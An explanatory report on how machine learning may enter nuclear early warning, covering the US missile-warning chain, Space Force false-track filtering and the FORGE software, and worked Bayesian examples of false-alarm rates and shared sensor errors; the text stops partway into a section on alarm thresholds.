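# Machine learning in nuclear command and control: false alarms, testing and retraining

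## What does nuclear command and control do, and where could a neural network fit?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, command posts, procedures and people that a country's leaders rely on to learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The American system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). They include satellites, radars, flying command posts and radio receivers aboard bombers. The Pentagon assigns the system five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and keeping those forces ready. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Larsen, 2019) reduces these to three: understanding the situation, deciding what to do and doing it.

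Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must ensure that nuclear forces can always carry out a president's order and that they never fire by accident or without one. These demands are in tension, and both bear on early warning, which detects missile launches, warns of them and assesses whether they are an attack. A missed attack could destroy forces before anyone orders their use, and a false alarm could lead to an order that nobody should have given. Early warning is also a likely place for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect artificial intelligence to enter NC3 mainly through warning and through software that helps commanders weigh their options, though they note that much of the system is classified and that they inferred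 a good deal from open sources.

The American system is the best documented. One detailed source is a 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, which released it with many passages blacked out. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) drew up an unofficial timetable of a Russian missile attack. Blair was a former launch officer and a long-standing critic of launching on warning.

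### One warning, minute by minute

The first sign of a missile is the heat of its exhaust, which early-warning satellites detect with infrared sensors during the boost phase, while the rocket engines burn. The satellites sit in high orbits from which they can watch wide areas of the Earth (SIPRI, *The role of space systems in nuclear deterrence*, 2023). Blair puts the first detection about one minute after launch, in a boost phase of four to seven minutes.

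A hot spot in a single image is weak evidence of a launch. Aurora, solar glare and interference can all resemble one, according to the Strategic Command instruction, and Hayes adds that the sensors also pick up jet afterburners. Software therefore tries to join successive detections into a track, a series that probably comes from one moving object. A common method is to predict where the object should appear in the next scan and look for a new detection in a small region around that point, which engineers call a gate. A climbing rocket appears in successive gates and so forms a track, which a single glint cannot do. Two satellites watching the same plume from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions. From the track, the software estimates a launch point, a heading and eventually an area of impact. Errors in joining detections can also cause one missile to be reported under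 two track numbers, and the instruction's term for this is "double release".

Officers then judge the event. Warning teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the skies over North America, have until about the fourth minute to report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to the continent. Most launches they see are real but pose no danger to it. Staff at the satellite control base in Colorado see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, Hayes reports, and can see hundreds in a day during a regional war. The teams also consider whether an attack would make sense given the international situation.

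Ground radars provide a second check once the missile has climbed into their view. American practice requires confirmation from two independent sources that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, and specialists call this dual phenomenology. It works because few things trigger a false alarm in both sensors at once. Sunlight on a cloud may register as heat on a satellite, but it returns no radar echo of an object in flight. Orbiting debris does return an echo, but it has no burning engine for a satellite to detect. The instruction rates a sensor system "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, so even with a green rating, part of that area may be covered only by the other kind of sensor.

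If the threat still looks real, officers convene a conference, which is a call over dedicated links that can escalate from duty officers to the president. Few calls escalate far. Hayes cites figures for the early 1980s in which only six events led to a threat assessment conference, compared with a much larger number of routine ones. Blair gives the following timetable for a case in which nothing stops the escalation.

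| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume |
| By 4 | Warning teams report their initial confidence |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, staff alert the president and connect advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm an attack |
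| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In this sequence the president hears of the attack and the options for responding before radar has confirmed it. Official descriptions order the steps differently. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, puts confirmation by two kinds of sensor before the conference. The two accounts may be compatible if the early call counts as provisional, but the difference matters to software designers because an error in the infrared data alone might reach the president several minutes before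 the second sensor could correct it.

Outside estimates of the time left for the decision itself vary widely. Blair's table leaves about seven minutes. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, give about 15 minutes, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three at best. These estimates probably cover different periods, since Lewis excludes the time spent establishing that an attack is under way.

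### Why launching before impact makes false alarms dangerous

Waiting would expose any false alarm. If the screens show 200 warheads due to land at noon and nothing has exploded by 12:15, the warning was wrong. Leaders can wait if they are prepared to absorb a first strike, and submarines on patrol, which an attacker cannot easily find, make it possible to retaliate afterwards.

Satellites can detect an incoming attack on missile silos, but nobody can move the missiles out of the way. Military planners therefore wanted the option to fire them before they were hit, called "launch on warning" or "launch under attack". A 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). The option entered official war plans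 under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Lewis stresses that once a president has used it, no one can countermand the order if the alarm turns out to be false.

The likelihood of such a mistake is in dispute. Chambers and colleagues call the chance of a massive American launch against no real threat "extremely low". They point out that officers identified every past false missile warning as false before it reached a presidential decision. Several administrations have also had a policy of not relying on launch under attack, and only a huge strike that seemed likely to succeed would put a president under real pressure to use it. They also argue that having the option helps deter an attack, because an attacker has less reason to strike if it cannot count on hitting the missiles in their silos.

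The record supports them on the facts, but it covers only a few events, and the best-known ones happened in peacetime. In 1979 a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. Both faults lay in computers downstream of the sensors, where having two kinds of sensor doesn't help unless someone checks what the satellites and radars are actually detecting. Officers also had reason to doubt their screens because the international scene was quiet, and they would not have that reason in a crisis. Chambers and colleagues themselves consider the risk of miscalculation greater in the middle of a conflict, when information is poor and time is short.

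### What is public about Russia and China

Russia also keeps a launch-on-warning posture, according to SIPRI, and combines infrared satellites with ground radars, as the United States does. The satellites have been the weak part. *Early warning*, a reference page on the Russian system, states that four satellites should be enough for continuous coverage of all potential launch areas but that reliable detection would probably take ten. Orbital data suggest that by the end of 2025 Russia may have had only one working satellite of the current type. If so, Russian officers may often have to judge a warning on radar alone, which detects a missile later in its flight. Warnings also reach the leadership differently in Russia than in the United States. Hruby and Miller describe an automated alert that goes straight to Russian leaders, while a duty officer reports over a separate channel and can argue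 that the alert is an error and should go no further.

China is newer to satellite early warning. As recently as 2021, Hruby and Miller wrote that it relied entirely on ground-based sensors. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese forces says China now has satellites that can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that it can get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. The report also judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for an "early warning counterstrike", according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

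It is unknown whether China requires two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not, though they concede that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence. They base this on Chinese technical journals, in which researchers emphasize speed and look for engineering solutions to false alarms. The lack of any mention of such a requirement in journals is weak evidence about secret procedures, but it is consistent with a 2018 survey they cite of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing an attack.

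### Hand-written rules and trained networks

Software has been part of this chain for decades. Saltini and colleagues describe existing systems that automatically raise an alert when the data pass a preset limit, for example when a heat signature is strong enough. A neural network changes where the limit comes from and what it applies to.

A program might examine one track and decide whether to raise an alarm based on its speed, altitude and infrared brightness, each scaled from 0 to 1. (All the numbers here are invented.) In a rules-based program, an engineer writes the test by hand. For example, the program raises the alarm if speed is above 0.5, altitude is above 0.4 and brightness is above 0.8. Anyone can read that rule and see why an object did or didn't trigger the alarm.

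A neural network works out a score instead. The simplest possible one has a single unit, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = 4 × speed + 3 × altitude + 5 × brightness − 7

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Object | Speed | Altitude | Brightness | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missile | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
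| Sunlight moving along high cloud | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Unusually dim missile | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Jet with afterburner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −2.1 | 0.11 |

The program raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that its designers choose. At a threshold of 0.5, it detects both missiles but also reports the cloud, which is a false positive (an alarm when there is nothing to report). At 0.8, it no longer reports the cloud, but it also misses the dim missile, which is a false negative (a real event that the system misses or dismisses). At 0.6, it makes both errors. No threshold gets all four objects right, because the cloud scores higher than the dim missile. Only better weights or an extra measurement would separate them.

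Warning crews face the same trade-off. In the part of the Strategic Command instruction that covers regional warning, a "false report" is a released report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria, and a "mission failure" is a qualifying missile that the operator did not report. According to the instruction, the balance between detection and error is adjustable, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". American forces use two settings for the same satellites. Regional commanders, whose troops may have only a few minutes to take cover, accept more false reports to get faster warning, while warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be unambiguous. As a safeguard, a regional operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis.

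In a real network, training sets the weights rather than a person. The program scores an example whose right answer is known, compares the score with that answer and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose the cloud is labelled "not a missile" in training, which means a target of 0. Its score was 0.65, so the weights must come down, and with a typical small step the weight on brightness falls from 5 to about 4.94. The other numbers shift a little too. Training repeats this over thousands or millions of examples until the scores stop improving. Each correction also changes the scores of other examples. This one lowers the dim missile's score from 0.57 to 0.54.

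Practical networks chain many such units in layers and can take in raw images or radar returns, so an engineer doesn't have to choose three measurements first. This lets them pick up patterns that no one could have written down as rules. But they have thousands to billions of weights, none of which can be read as a rule like "brightness above 0.8". Hruby and Miller note that engineers can look up a network's parameters and still be unable to establish why training arrived at them. Both kinds of program can fail abruptly when they meet a situation that their rules or training examples don't cover, but engineers can at least inspect a set of rules for gaps. Aircraft autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power plants use hand-written rules. Hruby and Miller report that three other analysts, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, think AI in nuclear systems will probably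 use them too, because the consequences of failure would be so severe.

### Four tasks along the chain

A network could clean up signals at the stage closest to the sensor, removing glare and interference from infrared frames or radar returns before passing them on. Hruby and Miller think analysis at satellite and radar sites could be faster and more complete before anything goes to NORAD. The risk is that the network could remove a faint missile plume by mistake, and officers further along would see no sign of the error.

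Once there is a track, a network could help identify whether the object is a missile, what type it is and, later in flight, whether it is a warhead or a decoy. Hruby and Miller suggest using a network to compare a new plume with the infrared signatures of earlier launches from the same place. Mistakes of type matter because the label attached to an event triggers particular actions at higher levels. Under the Strategic Command instruction, wrong typing is a reportable error.

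Fusing sensors is the most attractive task for a neural network and also the most awkward. A network that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data can compensate for a noisy sensor and keep working when one fails. But dual phenomenology depends on officers knowing that two separate instruments, each judged separately, agree. If the network gives them one combined score of 0.97, they may be unable to tell whether both sensors detected a missile or one detected it very strongly. Richter and Tom fear that operators short of time would rely on the high combined score. Fusion will destroy the two-sensor check unless designers set out to preserve it, which they can do by keeping a separate assessment for each type of sensor and using the fused result only as advice. Richter and Tom say that evidence of such an arrangement would make them more confident that China has a two-sensor safeguard.

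The last task is to watch the warning system itself for faults and intrusions. In this task, called anomaly detection, the network learns what normal operation looks like, such as usual message traffic and sensor behaviour, and flags departures from it. It might have helped with a fault like the bad chip of 1980. Civilian networks have used automated tools against intruders since at least 2005, according to Hruby and Miller, who warn that any AI component also gives an attacker something new to subvert. The detector's false positives can be dangerous even though it never reports a missile. American regional warning crews may shut off their own reporting links to stop bad data from spreading, and a mistaken fault alarm during a real attack could lead them to cut off a working sensor.

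## Where is machine learning already used or being bought for missile warning?

The clearest public evidence comes from the US Space Force, which operates the American early-warning satellites and buys the software that turns their data into tracks. Its current satellites belong mainly to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of an older series, the Defense Support Program, in September 2026. Those satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, and better sensors make it harder to tell such events from missile launches. John Stengel, a director at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

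### False Track Reduction using Machine Learning

Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, held a competition in 2022 for staff ideas to improve existing systems. The organisers hoped for results in months rather than years, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. Anita McCorvey and her team, who maintain the missile-warning satellites, won first prize for their proposal, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. The prize provided $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget, according to Sodders's official article from late 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Northrop Grumman developed the software.

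McCorvey's team reported that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies only five or six real events a month, but Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift. The two counts may cover different kinds of event or come from different stages of processing. The 1,200-to-1 ratio is therefore a rough guide to how rare real events are, and that rarity limits how often any alarm can be right.

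The existing software still finds hot spots and joins them into tracks. The new program then uses dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, to classify the event as real or false in real time. Northrop trained it on real-world data. Public descriptions don't specify the type of model beyond "machine learning", so it may not be a neural network. Engineers often use other methods, such as decision trees, when the input is a few dozen measurements.

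A filter in this position receives only tracks that the older software has already formed. It can remove false alarms, or a real missile's track by mistake, but it can't create an alarm that operators would not have seen without it. Operators may also come to trust whatever gets through, so a false track that passes the filter may seem more credible than it would have without it.

The evidence that the filter works is a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks. Sodders reports that the filter could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. At the stated ratio, this cut would leave about 240 false tracks for every real one.

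Engineers can get a result like this from the way they choose the threshold. Suppose they score every track, find the real missile with the lowest score and set the threshold just below it. The filter then loses no real event in that sample, and the 80 per cent is the share of false tracks that scored below the threshold. A fair test would use tracks that played no part in training the model or choosing the threshold. The team may have done this, but the official article doesn't describe how the tracks were split. It also doesn't give the number of real events among the 100,000 tracks, which affects how much a record of zero misses can prove. If the sample had the same mix as the operators' workload, it contained only about 83 real events.

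Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that some tracks never reach a screen. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software marks a track as unlikely to be a missile but still shows it to the operator, who decides. Operators can't catch a real missile that the software has misjudged if its track is hidden from them. They can if the track is only marked, but they still have to look at every track, so much of the promised reduction in work disappears unless they learn to skip the ones marked unlikely.

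*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research prototype that goes further in advising operators. It is a dashboard for infrared satellite data that combines a classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a new track with historical ones. Its developers trained the components on synthetic data and tried the system with six Space Force satellite operators. A trial that small can't establish how rarely such a system would fail.

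### Did the filter enter service?

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025), and Northrop was aiming for the same date. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would go into the SBIRS ground stations and start work in 2025.

Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that this happened, and there are no public figures for the filter's performance in service. The filter may be running without publicity, as military software often does. It may also have become obsolete, because the Space Force was already replacing the ground software it was meant to fit into. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a result from development and doesn't show how well the filter works in service.

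The filter would need regular updates. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, Northrop has to add them to the training scenarios. Each addition would make the model different from the one tested in the proof of concept.

### The FORGE ground system

The replacement, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), has four parts: a framework of computers and basic software, the processing applications that turn sensor data into tracks, a system for controlling the satellites, and relay ground stations. SciTec, a contractor that Firefly Aerospace has since acquired, writes the processing applications. The main dates come from announcements by Space Systems Command and SciTec (2025), Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, and Griffith's *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (2026).

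| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | The Space Force signs the first contract, for the framework |
| August 2022 | SciTec wins the contract for processing applications after a year-long competition |
| March 2023 | SciTec wins further work on processing for particular sensors |
| April 2024 | The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepts the framework |
| April 2025 | SciTec wins a $259 million contract to complete the framework |
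| September 2025 | The 11th squadron accepts the processing applications |
| October 2026 | SciTec adds new infrared data from geosynchronous orbit |
| Early 2027 (planned) | FORGE begins supporting the 2nd Space Warning Squadron |

The evidence that FORGE contains learned software comes from the company that sells it. When the 11th squadron accepted the processing applications, SciTec's technical adviser Matt McHugh said they had "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning artificial intelligence and machine learning at every stage of processing. David Simenc, another SciTec executive, had used the same phrase in a sponsored interview, Breaking Defense's *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024). In their notices of the September 2025 delivery, Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command promised greater accuracy and faster detection but did not mention machine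 learning. It is reasonable to believe SciTec that some learned components are in use, but there is no public information on which tasks they perform, whether they are neural networks or how often they err.

Those details matter because FORGE works closer to the sensors than the Northrop filter does. Simenc and McHugh said the new processing makes the system more sensitive, so that it detects "more and stealthier threats sooner". If a learned component helps decide which faint signals count as detections, it could generate tracks that the old software would not have formed, and some of those would be false. Simenc said the newer satellites themselves already bring "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms".

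Simenc said the government chose SciTec through an open competition based on "hard data and blind testing". Such a competition is better evidence than a company's own demonstration. It showed that SciTec's software beat its rivals' at the time, but the company has not published error rates. SciTec was also using simulation to show that the software could handle data from satellites not yet in orbit. A simulation can test whether the software copes with the volume and format of new data, but it can reproduce only the false alarms its designers thought to include.

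The software will also keep changing. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages the programme, told Sodders that "by design we should never be done", because new sensors will keep arriving. Another official said updates could come once or a couple of times a year, according to DefenseScoop (2025). SciTec advertises continuous improvements to the working system. Some of these updates may not change the learned components, but it isn't clear from public descriptions which ones do.

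FORGE could eventually handle radar data as well. Groller said it would take in data from ground sensors such as the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, which detect and track long-range missiles. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a senior official on the programme, said FORGE could, for example, match a satellite detection with information from a ground radar. Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced that in August 2026 SciTec also won a contract worth about $94 million to modernise ground-based radars around a common design.

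Matching satellite and radar evidence could speed up confirmation, and these plans don't require the software to merge the two into a single score. But if one company's software processes both streams, a shared fault could produce the same false result in each and defeat the two-sensor check. This is an inference from the contracts, since officials have not described how FORGE would keep the two assessments separate.

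### Is any of this inside nuclear command and control?

The same satellites serve several purposes, so where a machine learning tool fits into missile warning depends on who uses its output. Mission Delta 4, the Space Force unit in charge of missile warning, provides both "strategic" warning of attacks on the homeland and "theatre" warning of regional launches. It also cues missile defences and collects technical intelligence. Software that sorts SBIRS tracks could therefore contribute directly to the warning that reaches the president, or it could serve only a regional commander or an analyst.

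FORGE's processing software has so far entered service only for less critical missions. According to Sodders, the Colorado centre that received it works on regional events and technical intelligence, while the 2nd Space Warning Squadron has the round-the-clock "no-fail" mission. DefenseScoop reported in March 2025 that the FORGE framework was already operational at the squadron, but the framework is the underlying computing platform, not the processing software, which SciTec describes as full of machine learning. In 2024 Simenc expected strategic operations to begin in 2026, but by spring 2025 officials were citing early 2027. If that date holds, software with documented claims of machine learning will take on national missile warning then.

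The Northrop filter's use in nuclear warning is likely but unconfirmed. Its data come from satellites that form part of early warning, and McCorvey spoke of the needs of "warfighters and decision makers", but the public descriptions do not name the squadrons that would use it.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* makes the broader claim that NC3 already uses "simpler forms of AI" in areas including early-warning sensors, but it does not name a system. Some writers also apply the term "AI" to hand-written rules. The memo therefore supports the view that some automation is in place, which few people dispute, but offers little evidence on whether any of it uses machine learning.

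US Strategic Command's statements are about intentions. In a 2024 speech, General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3, according to STRATCOM. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that he included artificial intelligence and machine learning among the updates NC3 needs. He also said that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Cotton did not identify a machine-learning system in service. His limit would allow a program that filters or labels tracks, even though such a program would affect what decision-makers see.

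### The Pentagon's request for a threat "synthesis engine"

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, requested proposals for a much broader tool. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for AI-based software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software should detect and classify events, attribute them to actors, distinguish objects that are close together and keep updating its models of how weapons perform.

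DIU set a maximum delay of five seconds between the arrival of data and their appearance on a display or in a query, with a goal of two seconds. The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of about five gigabytes. Its alerts must carry confidence scores, and users must be able to see the reasoning behind each alert and where the data came from. Some outputs would go to people as visual displays, and others would go directly to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". DIU wants the alerts to work whether an analyst approves each step, a person only supervises, or the process is automated.

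The request does not mention nuclear forces, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats it as a missile-defence project. The time limits fit that reading, since a defender choosing which interceptor to fire may have only seconds, while the nuclear warning teams in Blair's timetable have about three minutes between the first detection and their first report. Peck also mentions two industry partnerships on AI for missile defence, Northrop with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI. Both are also outside NC3, as far as anyone has disclosed.

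A tool outside NC3 can still influence it, because a synthesis engine could supply part of the international picture that nuclear warning teams use to judge an alarm. If the engine wrongly reported that a rival was preparing missiles for launch, a false missile track an hour later would look more believable, even without a direct connection between the engine and the warning system. The engine's machine-to-machine outputs would make such a connection easier to build later, but DIU has not announced one.

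DIU's request to companies gave numbers for delay and data volume but none for false alarms or missed events. Companies must give the government documentation for evaluating their models and their training and test data. However, a demonstrated ability to validate a model against realistic operational cases is optional, as is support for automated retraining and deployment, though either would set a proposal apart. This was an early request for prototypes, and stricter tests may follow. Still, a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition, so evidence from the prototype stage could matter a lot.

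### Russia, China and other nuclear states

There is less public evidence about other countries, and most of it is indirect. For China, it consists largely of the technical journals that Richter and Tom examined. Such research makes it plausible that China is developing learned filters or sensor fusion for its new warning satellites, but it doesn't establish that a Chinese warning centre uses either, because researchers publish many methods that no military adopts.

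When people speak of AI in nuclear warning, they sometimes mean something like the automated alert that Hruby and Miller describe in Russia. A fixed rule can also send such an alert, so its existence doesn't show whether machine learning is involved. Russia's shortage of working satellites gives it a motive to get more out of the data it has, but may also leave it with fewer recent examples for training. Both points are inferences about incentives.

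Some allied governments may receive missile warnings from the United States that were shaped by a model they neither trained nor tested. Mission Delta 4 supplies missile warning to international partners as well as to American commanders, according to Space Operations Command, and FORGE will process more of that data as its use spreads. The lack of disclosures comparable to the American ones from other nuclear states is weak evidence about whether their own systems use machine learning, since a government can adopt such software without announcing it.

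## How often would a very accurate detector still raise a false alarm?

How much an officer should believe an alarm depends on both the detector's error rate and the base rate, which is how common real events are among everything the detector examines. When real events are very rare, most alarms are false even if the detector seldom makes a mistake. For the same reason, a high accuracy figure can mislead. A program that could never raise an alarm would have been right about missile attacks on the United States every day so far. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that because attacks almost never happen, software that reports "no attack" will nearly always be correct, and its users may come to overrate it.

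Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the error rates with the base rate:

P(real | alarm) = P(alarm | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(alarm | real) × P(real) + P(alarm | not real) × P(not real)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that an event is real, given that the detector raised an alarm. P(real) is the base rate, which statisticians also call the prior because it is the probability an observer should assign before the alarm. P(alarm | real) is the detector's sensitivity, the share of real events it reports. P(alarm | not real) is its false-positive rate. The right side divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm.

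The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that an event is real after an alarm equal the odds before the alarm, multiplied by the sensitivity and divided by the false-positive rate.

### The Space Force's tracks

Sodders reports 1,200 false tracks for every real one, so the chance that any given Space Force track is real is 1 in 1,201, or about 0.08 per cent. In development, the machine-learning filter passed every real track and 20 per cent of the false ones. Passing the filter therefore multiplies the odds that a track is real by five (1 divided by 0.2), from 1:1,200 to 1:240, which raises the probability to about 0.4 per cent. The filter would cut the number of tracks the crew had to examine from 6,500 a month to about 1,300. But a crew member who assumed that a track was probably real because it had passed the filter would be wrong about 240 times out of 241. A filter would have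 to reject 99.92 per cent of false tracks, without losing any missiles, to make a displayed track as likely to be real as false.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many things the detector examines. A detector that wrongly raises an alarm on one false track in a million would produce a false alarm about once every 13 years at 6,500 tracks a month. If the same error rate applied to images, and the detector examined a new one every ten seconds, it would produce about three false alarms a year. A claim such as "one error in a million" therefore means little unless the unit is stated, such as tracks or images. McCorvey's team expected the number of tracks to grow as more satellites entered service, which would raise the number of false alarms each year even if the error rate stayed the same.

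### An attack alarm on an ordinary day

The base rate of nuclear attacks is far lower than that of missile launches, because nearly all the missiles that satellites detect are tests or regional launches. Nobody knows the daily probability of a nuclear attack, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the probability is one in a million, and a detector reports 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years.

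Over 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would report 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

Better sensitivity would barely change the share of alarms that are true, which would still be about 9 per cent if the detector caught every attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one day in a million would raise that share to about 50 per cent. The assumed frequency of attacks matters just as much. If attacks were ten times rarer, only about 1 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be true.

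### What a second sensor adds

The statistical case for dual phenomenology can be shown by adding a second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, and both would report a real attack about 98 per cent of the time. If both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is more than 99.9 per cent.

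Requiring sensors to agree raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 to 2 per cent. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, describe a similar problem in the satellite network that detects nuclear explosions. If the ground software needs several sensors to agree before it issues a report, some real explosions go unreported, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh calculated that radar might confirm a submarine-launched missile only 2.5 minutes before impact.

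The 99.9 per cent figure depends on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. If a common cause sometimes triggers false alarms on both, the benefit of a second sensor shrinks quickly. The table uses the same illustrative rates as before.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that also appear on the other | False double alarms in 100 million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
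|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 0.01 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 9% |

If the sensors share a tenth of their false alarms, an alarm from both is about as likely to be false as true. The second sensor doesn't screen out any false alarms if the two share all of them.

Marsh's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent. She assumed one false alarm a year, based on the American record, and calculated how often a second would follow within 27 minutes, which would leave both on the screens for the three minutes she allowed for carrying out a launch order. The chance is 27 minutes divided by the minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of 19,467 years. Marsh considered this figure cautious because it also counted coincidences between two sensors of the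 same type. But if one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both types of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. A president would still have to decide to launch, so neither figure is an estimate of how often accidental war would occur.

### How sensors and networks come to share errors

Using sensors that rely on different physics helps prevent false alarms from glare and debris, but it helps much less when both sensors detect a real rocket that is not part of an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The "fan" of places where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Infrared satellites and radar could both have detected these missiles correctly, so a second sensor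 could help only by measuring the missile's path more accurately.

Computers can also introduce a shared error after the sensors have collected their data, as when one network combines both streams. Suppose a very small network, again with invented numbers, calculates z = 6 × infrared + 6 × radar − 5, turns z into a score between 0 and 1 as in the earlier example, and raises an alarm above 0.7. Moderate signals of 0.5 from both sensors give a score of 0.73. An infrared signal of 0.95 with almost no radar return, 0.05, also gives 0.73. In the second case the network has raised an alarm on the evidence of one sensor. Its false-alarm rate is that of a single detector, so it would be wrong to multiply two small probabilities to get one in 10 billion. Training could produce a network that effectively requires both signals, but its designers would have to demonstrate that it does.

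Keeping a separate network for each sensor removes that problem, but the networks can still make mistakes for the same reason. No one has many recordings of real nuclear attacks, so both networks would probably learn from simulated ones. Falcone and colleagues note that such simulations depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles, which may be wrong. If the simulations label every rocket rising from a certain stretch of sea as an attack, an infrared network and a radar network can both learn that mistake, and one research rocket could then trigger a false alarm in both. Two networks that read the same sensor are even more likely to be wrong together, because they also share its noise and faults.

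This argument is based on how training works, and there are no public measurements of how often real warning networks err together. The table suggests that designers should measure this overlap. If they know only each network's false-alarm rate, they can't say whether a double alarm deserves 99 per cent confidence or 50 per cent.

Using different software in different places gives some protection, though it is awkward to run. Bowsher told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD's computers and those of three other command centres could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this as a problem in 1980 and resolved about half the differences. Officers need consistent information, but disagreement between screens can also expose a fault, as it did in 1980. If every command centre ran the same network, officers would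 lose that clue whenever the network made a mistake.

### Where to set the threshold

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missed launches and false alarms "a continuing problem". The right threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

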